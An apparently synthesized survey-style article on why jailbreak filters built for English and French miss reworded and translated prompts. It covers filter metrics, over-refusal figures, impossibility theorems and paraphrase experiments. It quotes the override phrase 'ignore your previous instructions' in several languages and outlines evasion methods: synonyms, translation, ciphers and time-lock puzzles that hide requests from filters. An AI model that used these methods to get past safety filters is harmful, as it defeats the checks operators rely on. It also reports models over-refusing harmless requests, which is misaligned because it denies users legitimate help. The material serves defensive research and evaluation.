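# Reworded and non-English prompts as gaps in jailbreak filters built for English and French

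## How prompt filters work and how their errors are counted

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model give help that its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Companies that build products on such models often add a filter, a component outside the model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Developers wrote or trained many of these filters for only a few languages, often English alone and sometimes English and French. Rewording or translating a request can get it past them. The size of this gap and how hard it is to close depend on how a filter classifies text and how people count its errors.

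The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes a jailbreak as a "direct" attack, meaning that the attacker is the person using the system. Prompt injection, a related attack, usually hides its instructions in material that an application passes to the model, such as a web page or an email. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) write in *PromptShield* that jailbreaks target the model's safety training, while injections target the task that the application set and may involve nothing harmful. Products often blur this distinction. The classifier described on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page labels both attacks "malicious", and the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" appears in both. Some of the most careful work on filter errors is about injection detectors. Its arithmetic also applies to jailbreak filters, though its exact figures may not.

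### Where the filter sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts these defences by when they act. A filter placed before the model reads the prompt, and if it blocks the prompt, the model never runs, which saves computation. A filter placed after the model reads the answer, so it can stop harmful text even when the prompt looked innocent, but it has to wait for the model to answer. Other defences work on the model's internal states while it runs, and most of these need access that customers of a closed model do not have.

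A product can also filter both prompts and answers. Meta built its Llama Guard 3 classifier to screen either, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the effect of adding it to Llama 3. In one category of harm, rule-breaking answers fell by 47% to 59%. False refusals rose by 25% to 102%, depending on whether the filter screened prompts, answers or both. Researchers call refusing or blocking a harmless request over-refusal, and stricter filters usually cause more of it.

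The filter is separate from the model's own trained refusals. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces something harmful, so a prompt that gets past the filter may still fail. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench*, a set of tests for injection detectors, that an honest user can sometimes overcome a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing, whereas a prompt the filter blocks never reaches the model.

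Multiplying a filter's miss rate by the rate at which the model answers attacks gives the share that gets past both only if the two fail independently. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model answers 10% of them, independent failures would let 1% through, but if both fail on the same prompts, 10% get through. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests put to Gemma-4-31B-IT. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. For this model at least, multiplying the rates therefore underestimates the share of harmful requests that gets through, and a filter's overall catch rate overstates what the filter adds to the model's own refusals.

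### Patterns, classifiers and embeddings

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) describes jailbreak defences as following the same path as older security tools, starting with string matching and regular expressions and later moving to machine learning. A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings, such as "the word 'ignore', then any spaces, then 'all'".

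A pattern filter looks for listed words, phrases or regular expressions. Shire and Kim's rule-based baseline detector follows the usual logic of blocking a prompt if any pattern matches, without weighing the match against other signs. Open Identity Platform (2026) published a working example for a gateway between an application and a model. Its code first tries to repair words with scrambled letters, then checks the text against a default list of English expressions. One expression matches the stock phrase "ignore all previous instructions" but requires the word "all", so the filter would catch "ignore your previous instructions" only if another rule on the list matched it.

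A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful or an attack. Its developers supply thousands of labelled examples, and the training process finds the features that separate them, so nobody has to write rules. In the sample code that Meta provides for Prompt Guard 2, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text that opens with the stock phrase scores 1.000. A classifier can give new wording a high score if it resembles the training examples in ways the model has learned. Large language models can do the same job and generate explanations of their decisions, but they need much more computing power.

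An embedding-based detector converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and judges the prompt by that list. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) stores embeddings of 13,811 known English attacks, finds the one closest to the incoming prompt by cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two lists), and blocks the prompt if the match is close enough. A prompt can match a stored attack even if they have no words in common. Galinkin and Sablotny also tried a hybrid in which a conventional classifier takes the embedding as its input.

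### An example with two rules

Suppose a pattern filter has one English rule, "ignore your previous instructions", and one French rule, "ignore tes instructions précédentes". The filter ignores capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match.

| Input | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore your previous instructions. | English | Blocked |
| Ignore tes instructions précédentes. | French | Blocked |
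| Disregard your earlier directions. | None | Passes |
| Ignoriere deine vorherigen Anweisungen. | None | Passes |
| Why is "ignore your previous instructions" such a famous phrase? | English | Blocked |

The top four inputs contain the same instruction, and the filter blocks two of them. It also blocks the fifth, a harmless question, because the question quotes the phrase.

The developer could add rules, but four verbs, three adjectives and four nouns make 48 English versions before any change in word order, and each further language needs its own list. The developer could instead loosen the English rule to match "ignore" followed at any point by "instructions". That would also catch the French sentence, since both words are spelled the same in French. It would still miss the German sentence, and it would block a question about whether it is safe to ignore the washing instructions on a wool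 jumper.

Trained detectors also make the quoting mistake. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work in which these models flagged harmless prompts just for containing words like "ignore" or "system". A classifier can learn to rely on such words, and it then makes the same errors as a keyword list.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

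A classifier or an embedding-based detector gives each prompt a score, and the filter blocks any prompt that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

The counts below are invented, for a filter that meets 100 attacks among 10,000 harmless prompts.

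| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Recall | False positive rate | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 300 | 90% | 3% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 1% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 20% |

Raising the threshold makes a filter flag fewer harmless prompts but miss more attacks. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a real system. Replacing a detector's default threshold of 0.9 with a recalculated one increased its recall from 0.638 to 0.868, with a slightly higher false positive rate.

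The last column shows why small false positive rates matter so much in security work. At the lowest threshold, the filter correctly allows 97% of harmless prompts, yet more than three quarters of the prompts it blocks are harmless, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Jacob and colleagues call this the base rate problem, and doubt that any model provider would accept a filter that wrongly blocks 3% of ordinary use. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, such a filter would wrongly block 30,000 of them.

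Researchers therefore commonly fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, and report the recall at that rate. Karne ran each monitor on 10,000 harmless chat prompts, set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, and kept that threshold for the attacks. Comparing filters at the same false positive rate prevents a filter from looking better just because it blocks more. The results also depend on which texts are used to set the threshold. Jacob and colleagues tuned theirs on their final test data, and write that they should have used separate data, as a developer in the field would have to.

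Recall alone can be very misleading, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 90.0% of the attacks but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts, many of them documentation and how-to guides, which are full of instructions. A classifier from the security company ProtectAI caught almost as many attacks (88.8%) but flagged only 7.0% of the harmless texts.

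### What a single score hides

Many papers summarise a detector with one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Take two attacks with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

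AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a detector ranks texts, but a product has to decide whether to allow or block each one. Akinrele and Gowda treat ranking and blocking as separate tests. Most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that no product could use, because they would block 10%, 30% or 60% of harmless prompts. In the comparison by Jacob and colleagues, the original Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than its rival InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate (12.8% versus 20.4%). Jacob and colleagues' own best detector had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but only 65.3% at 0.1%.

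Each of these figures describes a filter's performance on a particular set of texts. Galinkin and Sablotny measured Prompt Guard's false positive rate on three collections of prompts and got 2%, 20% and 51%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at a 1% false positive rate for the same model, while Jacob and colleagues found 12.8% on their benchmark. Part of that difference may be because Jacob and colleagues credited the model only when it chose its "injection" label. Much of the rest is probably due to distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector was built on and those it is used on. A new language or vocabulary can create such a shift.

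The attack success rate is properly the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, which depends on both the filter and the model. Some studies of detectors use the same name for the share of attacks that the filter fails to flag, which equals one minus recall. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* uses this second measure and labels it a proxy. A success rate of 30% in that sense could mean very little harm if the model refuses most of the attacks that get through.

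### Why developers start with patterns and few languages

Wang and colleagues describe rule-based filters as efficient and easy to interpret. A regular expression runs almost instantly on ordinary hardware, costs almost nothing, and makes it easy to see why a prompt was blocked. Pattern filters can also be very precise. *The Mirror Design Pattern*, a 2026 paper on injection detection, tested 75 hand-written expressions covering ten categories of attack. Of the prompts they flagged, 99.2% were attacks, but they caught only 14.1% of the attacks in the test, while a small trained classifier caught about 96%. A developer who looks only at the list of blocked prompts will see an almost perfect record, because that list leaves out the attacks the patterns missed.

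Filters cover few languages for similarly ordinary reasons. Developers write rules in languages they can read, for the users they already have, and test them on the data at hand, much of which is in English. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on 20,000 English texts, and Shire and Kim restricted their benchmark to English and left multilingual attacks to future work. Limited computing power is another reason. Meta offers Prompt Guard 2 in a larger size, trained on English and non-English attacks, and in a smaller one that it suggests for developers who have limited computing power and handle only English text. Commercial filters, such as the Amazon tier for English, French and Spanish, can also cover few languages.

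If the Montreal developer tested the two rules on only the English and French phrases they were written for, the measured recall would be 100%. The German sentence would lower that figure only if the test included it.

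## Theoretical arguments on what a filter can and cannot recognise

Suppose a request has five content words, with six equally suitable synonyms for each position. A writer can then word it in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways without changing the word order. Three sentence structures raise the total to 23,328, and ten languages with similar vocabularies raise it to more than 230,000.

A list with one exact phrase per rule is impractical, since a request with five slots and six alternatives per slot would need 7,776 rules. A single regular expression can match all of these wordings, and its author has to list only 30 words. But it misses any wording that contains even one word the author forgot. An author who thinks of five of the six synonyms for each slot covers 5⁵ = 3,125 wordings, or 40% of the total. An author who thinks of four covers 1,024, or 13%.

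The figure of 7,776 is only an illustration. Some combinations would sound odd or shift the meaning, and the model might refuse many of the rest. The argument holds as long as the number of possible wordings grows by multiplication and the list grows only by addition.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call pattern filtering "syntactic" and contrast it with "semantic" filtering, which judges what a text means or does. A text can pass every syntactic check and still have a forbidden meaning. One syntactic filter they describe does give firm control over single messages, by allowing only inputs and outputs that the provider has approved in advance. The model then works as a large lookup table, which removes most of the reason for using a language model.

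Classifiers and embedding-based detectors avoid the counting problem because they can score wordings that nobody listed. They depend instead on harmful requests sharing features that a detector can find. For embeddings, this means that harmful intent must occupy one region of the embedding space.

### Models that understand more than their safeguards cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces many of the gaps in trained safeguards to the way developers train language models. A model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, and its developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model therefore has abilities that its safety training did not cover, including languages, registers and formats, and it can answer a harmful request that draws on one of them. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. It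 also describes competing objectives, a separate weakness that has less to do with vocabulary or language, in which a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse.

Their clearest evidence for the mismatch comes from requests written in a machine encoding of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was capable enough to read them. It gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests arrived unaltered. By the same logic, a company that upgrades its model but keeps its old filter may open a gap.

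Wei and colleagues list synonyms and translation among the ways to exploit the mismatch, but none of the 30 methods in their results is a plain synonym swap or translation. They also mention earlier claims that safety training carries over between languages, and respond only that their results call for caution.

Most of their paper is about the model's own refusals, but they extend the argument to filters: a less capable model may fail to recognise a threat that the main model can read. A German request sent past an English and French filter is a good example. Their remedy is "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Here, parity can be limited to language, since the filter has to read German about as well as the model does but can be much worse at physics or programming. For widely used languages, the mismatch argument is therefore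 a reason to train filters on more languages, and it does not show that small filters must fail.

Adding coverage for known attacks leaves unknown ones uncovered. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request in that format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test set, at least one other attack method worked on the model.

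The mismatch remains a hypothesis about what causes these failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly, and on models from 2023. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from attacks that combine techniques safety training had defended against individually.

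### Undecidability

Better training data would shrink the mismatch, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that one difficulty would remain no matter how good the data is. They start with prompts and answers that contain computer programs, which a provider may want to allow or block depending on what the programs do.

It rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A perfect filter for harmful programs would provide such a procedure:

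1. Take any program P, and ask whether it stops.
2. Write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something forbidden only after P has stopped.
3. The new program does the forbidden thing if P stops, and never does it otherwise.
4. A filter that always judged the new program correctly would therefore also settle whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P, so no such filter exists.

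*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on the same kind of limit, credits a construction like this to Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises it to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Behaving as the provider permits is such a property. A filter can easily tell whether a text is a program, so a method for judging every text by its meaning would also judge every program. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering by meaning is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

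The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and running time, a provider who judges them by behaviour, and a filter that must always answer correctly. Real computers have limited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to them. Even if a problem is limited, it can still be too large to solve. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) puts the number of cases for an AI agent with N tools, M settings per tool and K steps at around M^(NK). Five tools, ten settings per tool and four steps give about 10²⁰ cases.

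Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the theorem applies to arbitrary systems, and they propose avoiding its limits by building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. A filter could also avoid these limits by blocking every program it cannot verify, but it would then block many harmless ones.

Undecidability explains very little about why filters miss reworded and translated requests. Anyone who reads German can recognise the German sentence in the earlier table as an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions, without predicting a program's behaviour. A filter misses the sentence because its developer did not include German.

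Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem that does hold for texts of limited length. It applies to a filter that reads only the model's answer, and makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as a cipher, if the user specifies it.
- The user can reverse the transformation, and the filter has no information about which one the user chose.
- A harmful answer still counts as harmful in disguise.

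For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden one into the permitted one, so the permitted text might be the forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must never let a disguised harmful answer through has to block it. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the provider can only allow everything or nothing.

Translating a prompt resembles encrypting it, except that everyone has access to the key. A developer can train a filter on German but not on a cipher that a user has just invented.

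### Filters with much less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on what filters can recognise without assuming unlimited memory. They show that when a filter has much less computing time than the model behind it, an attacker can exploit the difference. The revised version is Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. The clearest account of the proof is in Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), *Lecture 18*, notes on an MIT lecture that Gluch gave.

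The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. The standard version relies on repeated squaring. For example, suppose the puzzle starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each squaring. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use this to take a shortcut. Ten squarings give 2 to the power 1,024, and the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a huge number of squarings, the maker still finishes quickly. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra processors do not help.

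In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. A language model writes text by making a series of random choices. Honest users' prompts can be imitated by such a model, which needs a supply of random digits.
2. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, in a form that looks like random digits to anyone without time to solve it.
3. The attacker uses those digits to generate a prompt. The prompt reads like an honest one, because an honest prompt comes from the same process with truly random digits.
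4. The target model works back from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.
5. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from honest ones, it could also tell the locked digits from random ones, which contradicts the security of the puzzle.

The filter blocks these attacks at almost the same rate as it blocks honest prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall on the attacks is barely above 1%, whatever data its developers used.

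The theorem depends on several conditions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which is widely believed but unproven. Honest prompts must vary enough to hide a puzzle, and harmful requests must be rare among all possible messages, so that honest users almost never make one by accident. The filter must also work without access to the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model can take t steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, that would mean filters with far fewer than a million steps. It does not cover a filter that does a tenth of the model's work. Ball and colleagues go further than their theorem when they conclude that filtering takes resources comparable to the model's own. They cite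 Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, as an example of how much smaller real filters are.

The most important condition is on the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show any deployed model to be open to jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. In the later version they add that a filter imposed by an outside body has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument when a regulator does not trust a model's developer, but a much weaker one when a company filters a model it trained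 itself and has no reason to suspect of hiding a puzzle solver.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these theorems concern the worst case. They prove that some input defeats the filter, but do not show how often an ordinary rewording does so or how long an attacker would have to search. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Position*, the later version of their paper, that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases, and that demanding a guarantee against them may be too strict.

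Two filters can both be compatible with the theorems and still differ greatly in practice. Suppose a filter misses one rewording in 20, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter misses one in 10,000, the chance is 0.2%. A provider can also suspend an account after a run of blocked prompts. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

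Measured results can look much better than the theorems might suggest. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that good detectors caught roughly 70% to 100% of prompts from known jailbreak methods, and that in most cases fewer than 5% got past all the defences. Methods that disguised the meaning of a request were harder to stop. These figures describe known attacks, so how well filters catch paraphrases needs to be measured separately.

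*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related impossibility result but warns against reading such results as proof that defence is futile. Its theorems cover only defences that leave harmless use intact and are "continuous", meaning that they treat nearly identical prompts in nearly identical ways. They do not cover discontinuous filters, combinations of several defences or human review. A filter that blocks every prompt scoring above a threshold seems to be discontinuous, since a tiny change in score can switch its decision.

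Two common replies to the impossibility arguments are to use a filter as capable as the model, or to let the filter read the answer as well as the prompt. Each reply works against some of the arguments:

| Argument | Filter as capable as the model | Filter that reads prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wordings | Escapes, because it needs no list | Helps a pattern filter only if the answer contains listed words |
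| Mismatch | Escapes for any language it reads as well as the model does | Escapes if the answer is in a language it covers |
| Undecidability | Does not escape | Does not escape |
| Disguised answers | Does not escape while the cipher is secret | Escapes this theorem |
| Time-lock puzzles in prompts | Escapes the main theorem | Escapes if the answer is plainly harmful |

A filter as capable as the model has time to solve the puzzle, so the main theorem of Ball and colleagues no longer applies. They also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public one. In those versions, the attacker can get past even a filter as powerful as the model, but only if the model cooperates. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that a filter that capable would be as hard to align as the model, and that if its owner could trust it, it might as well replace the model.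 They add that attackers could design prompts to fool the filter. The replacement objection seems weak for a company that already trusts its model with most requests and wants a second check on the rest, though the company would have to pay for the extra computing.

Checking the model's answer helps most when harm is easy to see, and Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. Their separate theorem on output filters covers answers with harm that only becomes clear later and that a filter cannot assess in the time it has, even if it runs for longer than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Most jailbreak filters target more obvious harm, such as instructions for a crime. Even so, if the model answers a German request in German, an output filter built for English and French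 has the same gap as the input filter.

Neither group's assumptions cover a filter that can read the model's internal states. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that external filters miss a rich source of evidence about what the model is doing. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that it can provide guarantees, since a detector that reads internal states is also a trained model and can make errors.

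## Experiments with reworded requests in the same language

People can reword a request in several ways, and a filter may withstand one and fail on another. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) divides "semantic rewriting" into two levels. At the word level, the writer swaps in synonyms, or reorders, adds or deletes words. At the sentence level, the writer rephrases the whole request. Both keep the intent of the request, so both produce paraphrases. Misspelling words or replacing letters with lookalikes is a separate technique, which the paper calls surface obfuscation.

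No list can hold every synonym, so pattern filters will miss some reworded requests, but how many they miss in practice is an open question. The evidence on classifiers is more divided. Some studies find that light rewording changes the classifier's verdict, while others find that hundreds of attempts get almost nothing through.

### A pattern list beside seven trained detectors

PIDS-Bench, the set of tests by Shire and Kim, has a main collection of 35,000 English prompts, a little over half of them injection attacks. The collection sets aside 27,093 prompts for training and 3,918 for testing. All paraphrases of one source prompt go into the same part, so no detector can do well just by recognising a reworded copy of something it trained on. Additional sets test for particular weaknesses using, for example, harmless prompts about security or attacks written in the vocabulary of a profession.

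For comparison, Shire and Kim wrote a simple pattern filter with four groups of keywords and regular expressions. The groups cover phrases that override the model's instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), role-play cues, and signs of encoded text. They did not change the list after testing began.

The patterns caught 3.5% of the attacks in the test (about 72 of 2,070). They flagged almost none of the ordinary harmless prompts, but they flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security (337 of 1,472), more than six times the rate for attacks.

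The filter even missed most attacks of the kind its first group of patterns targets, which openly tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. These make up about 29% of the attacks in the main collection. Even if every match had been an attack of this kind, the patterns would have caught only about one in eight of them. Shire and Kim intended the list as a lower bound, and a longer one would probably do better, as the 75 expressions in *The Mirror Design Pattern* did on a different test.

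All seven trained detectors caught far more attacks, and four of them also flagged more of the harmless security prompts:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| Word-weighting classifier | about 98% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | about 99% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | about 99% | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
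| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 18.0% |

Shire and Kim trained the first three classifiers themselves, and the recalls for those three are estimates from other figures in their paper. These classifiers had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same sources as their training data. The last four are ready-made models, so their results better indicate how well a filter detects attacks from other sources. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, which many injections lack, and this partly explains its low recall.

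The word-weighting classifier gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then combines the weights into a score. Words that strongly raise the score include "disregard", "guidelines", "directives" and "hidden". A harmless question about why an override phrase is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.717, above the threshold of 0.5. DistilBERT and DeBERTa are compact language models that read words in context, and their weights are much harder to interpret. Shire and Kim suspect that these models rely on similar cues, but have not tested this.

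Raising the threshold would not remove most of these false alarms. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to its training data, which helped only with prompts in the same style. On similar prompts they wrote for the test, its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On security prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, it only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. Quadrupling the number of added examples from about 100 made no clear difference either.

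New vocabulary affected recall just as unevenly. GPT-4o-mini wrote 250 attacks for each of four fields (medicine, law, finance and programming), using the field's own vocabulary. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% of those in programming, where the much simpler word-weighting classifier caught 91.6%. In law, both classifiers caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, though DistilBERT's false-positive rate varied widely between training runs.

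The ready-made models were just as unpredictable. Prompt Guard 2's F1 score dropped from 0.54 on the main test to 0.19 on the four fields, while Llama Guard's rose from 0.57 to 0.79. F1 scores range from 0 to 1 and are lower when a detector misses attacks or flags harmless texts.

Formatting can matter even when the prompt stays the same. Shire and Kim presented each of 333 harmless security prompts in three new ways, such as inside a JSON field or in the middle of a longer passage. DeBERTa flagged 81% of these versions, compared with 38% of the full set of security prompts in their original form.

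These experiments change the vocabulary, the subject or the format, but they do not compare an attack with its paraphrase. The attacks in the four fields were new, and Shire and Kim list semantic paraphrase as an open question.

### Guard models that change their verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested paraphrasing more directly in *Guarding the Meaning*. They examined six guard models (classifiers built on language models), two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They reworded a model's answers but not the user's prompts, so their results apply directly to output filters and only indirectly to filters that read prompts.

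The procedure had four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection built for research on hate speech.
2. The same model reworded each answer several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone.
3. The same model then acted as judge and discarded rewordings that it thought had changed the meaning.
4. Each guard model scored the original and the remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A verdict "flipped" if a paraphrase fell on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

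Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard model had confidently rated safe, with scores of 0.75 or more, had even one paraphrase that the model rated unsafe. Of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe, with scores of 0.25 or less, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, depending on the model. A change from unsafe to safe is more dangerous because it lets harmful text through.

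These rates count cases where at least one paraphrase causes a flip, so they rise with the number of paraphrases. They are relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but they greatly overstate how often a single rewording succeeds. The rates for unsafe answers may also rest on very few examples, since three of the six are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, and small groups tend to produce such round percentages.

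The judge is another weak point. Pinneri and Louizos checked it on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close matches, and it accepted 57% of all the close matches. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised the share of accepted pairs that were close matches to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of all the close matches. In the main experiment, the share of accepted pairs that weren't close matches was probably below 36%, because most deliberate paraphrases are presumably close matches, compared with only a quarter of the test pairs.

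Some doubtful paraphrases remained. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Only the second sentence allows authorised people in, so the different scores are not clearly a mistake.

Safety scores also varied widely across paraphrases that people wrote and checked. Pinneri and Louizos compiled a set of polite refusals. Llama Guard gave one of them, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?", an average safety score of 0.96 across many prompts. For at least one prompt, however, it scored that sentence 0.98 lower than a more conventional refusal. Averages can hide failures like this one, so a developer might never see them, even though an attacker could look for them.

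To make verdicts more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases in a set the same target score, which requires no human labels. Using the average score as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and reduced accuracy. When a few paraphrases score far above or below the rest, their own method sets the target nearer the main group. For example, if four paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, the average is 0.34, but their method sets the target at about 0.14, so training mostly lowers the outlier's score. When scores are evenly spread, the method sets the target slightly below the middle as a precaution.

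The training reduced flips in all six models. The average flip rate across the three confidence bands fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate test with human labels, rose by one to three percentage points in five of the models and barely changed in the sixth.

A more consistent filter is not necessarily accurate, though. The smaller ShieldGemma became less sensitive to wording, with its flip rate falling from 35% to 7%, but it still judged only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

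The repair also carried over only partly to new styles. Pinneri and Louizos tested the trained models on answers in Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Flips fell in every model among answers confidently rated unsafe, but rose in three of the six among answers confidently rated safe. Those three models became more likely to reject a harmless answer because of its style.

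### Tests in which classifiers held up

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether an attacking model could reword harmful prompts to get them past a classifier. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa that Leong had trained further on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts. The attacking model, GPT-5.1, reworded each of 30 harmful prompts over 20 rounds, receiving the classifier's score for each attempt and trying to bring it below 0.5. It succeeded with one prompt, which scored 0.47. A second model, GPT-4o mini, checked that rewording and gave it the maximum score for harm. Standard jailbreak templates got past the classifier 1% of the time.

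One success in 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17% for the true rate. An experiment would need roughly 190 prompts in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 3% rate from a 10% one. Leong had planned 10,000 attempts, with 100 prompts and 100 rounds, but made 600. More rounds on the same prompts could only have added successes. Leong also dropped a planned check that the rewordings kept their original meaning, so the single success may not have been a true paraphrase, although the second model's score suggests that it was still harmful.

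A classifier can also catch reworded requests just because it flags too many prompts. Leong assembled a varied set of prompts to represent harmless everyday traffic, and the same version of DeBERTa scored 62% of the set's creative-writing prompts above 0.5. The 1-in-30 result would be more informative if measured at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* also reports positive results for filters, and covers more of them. It tested six filters on ten published attack methods, built on 417 harmful requests, and on 417 harmless prompts about matching topics. Nearly every attack method could be reliably detected by at least one filter.

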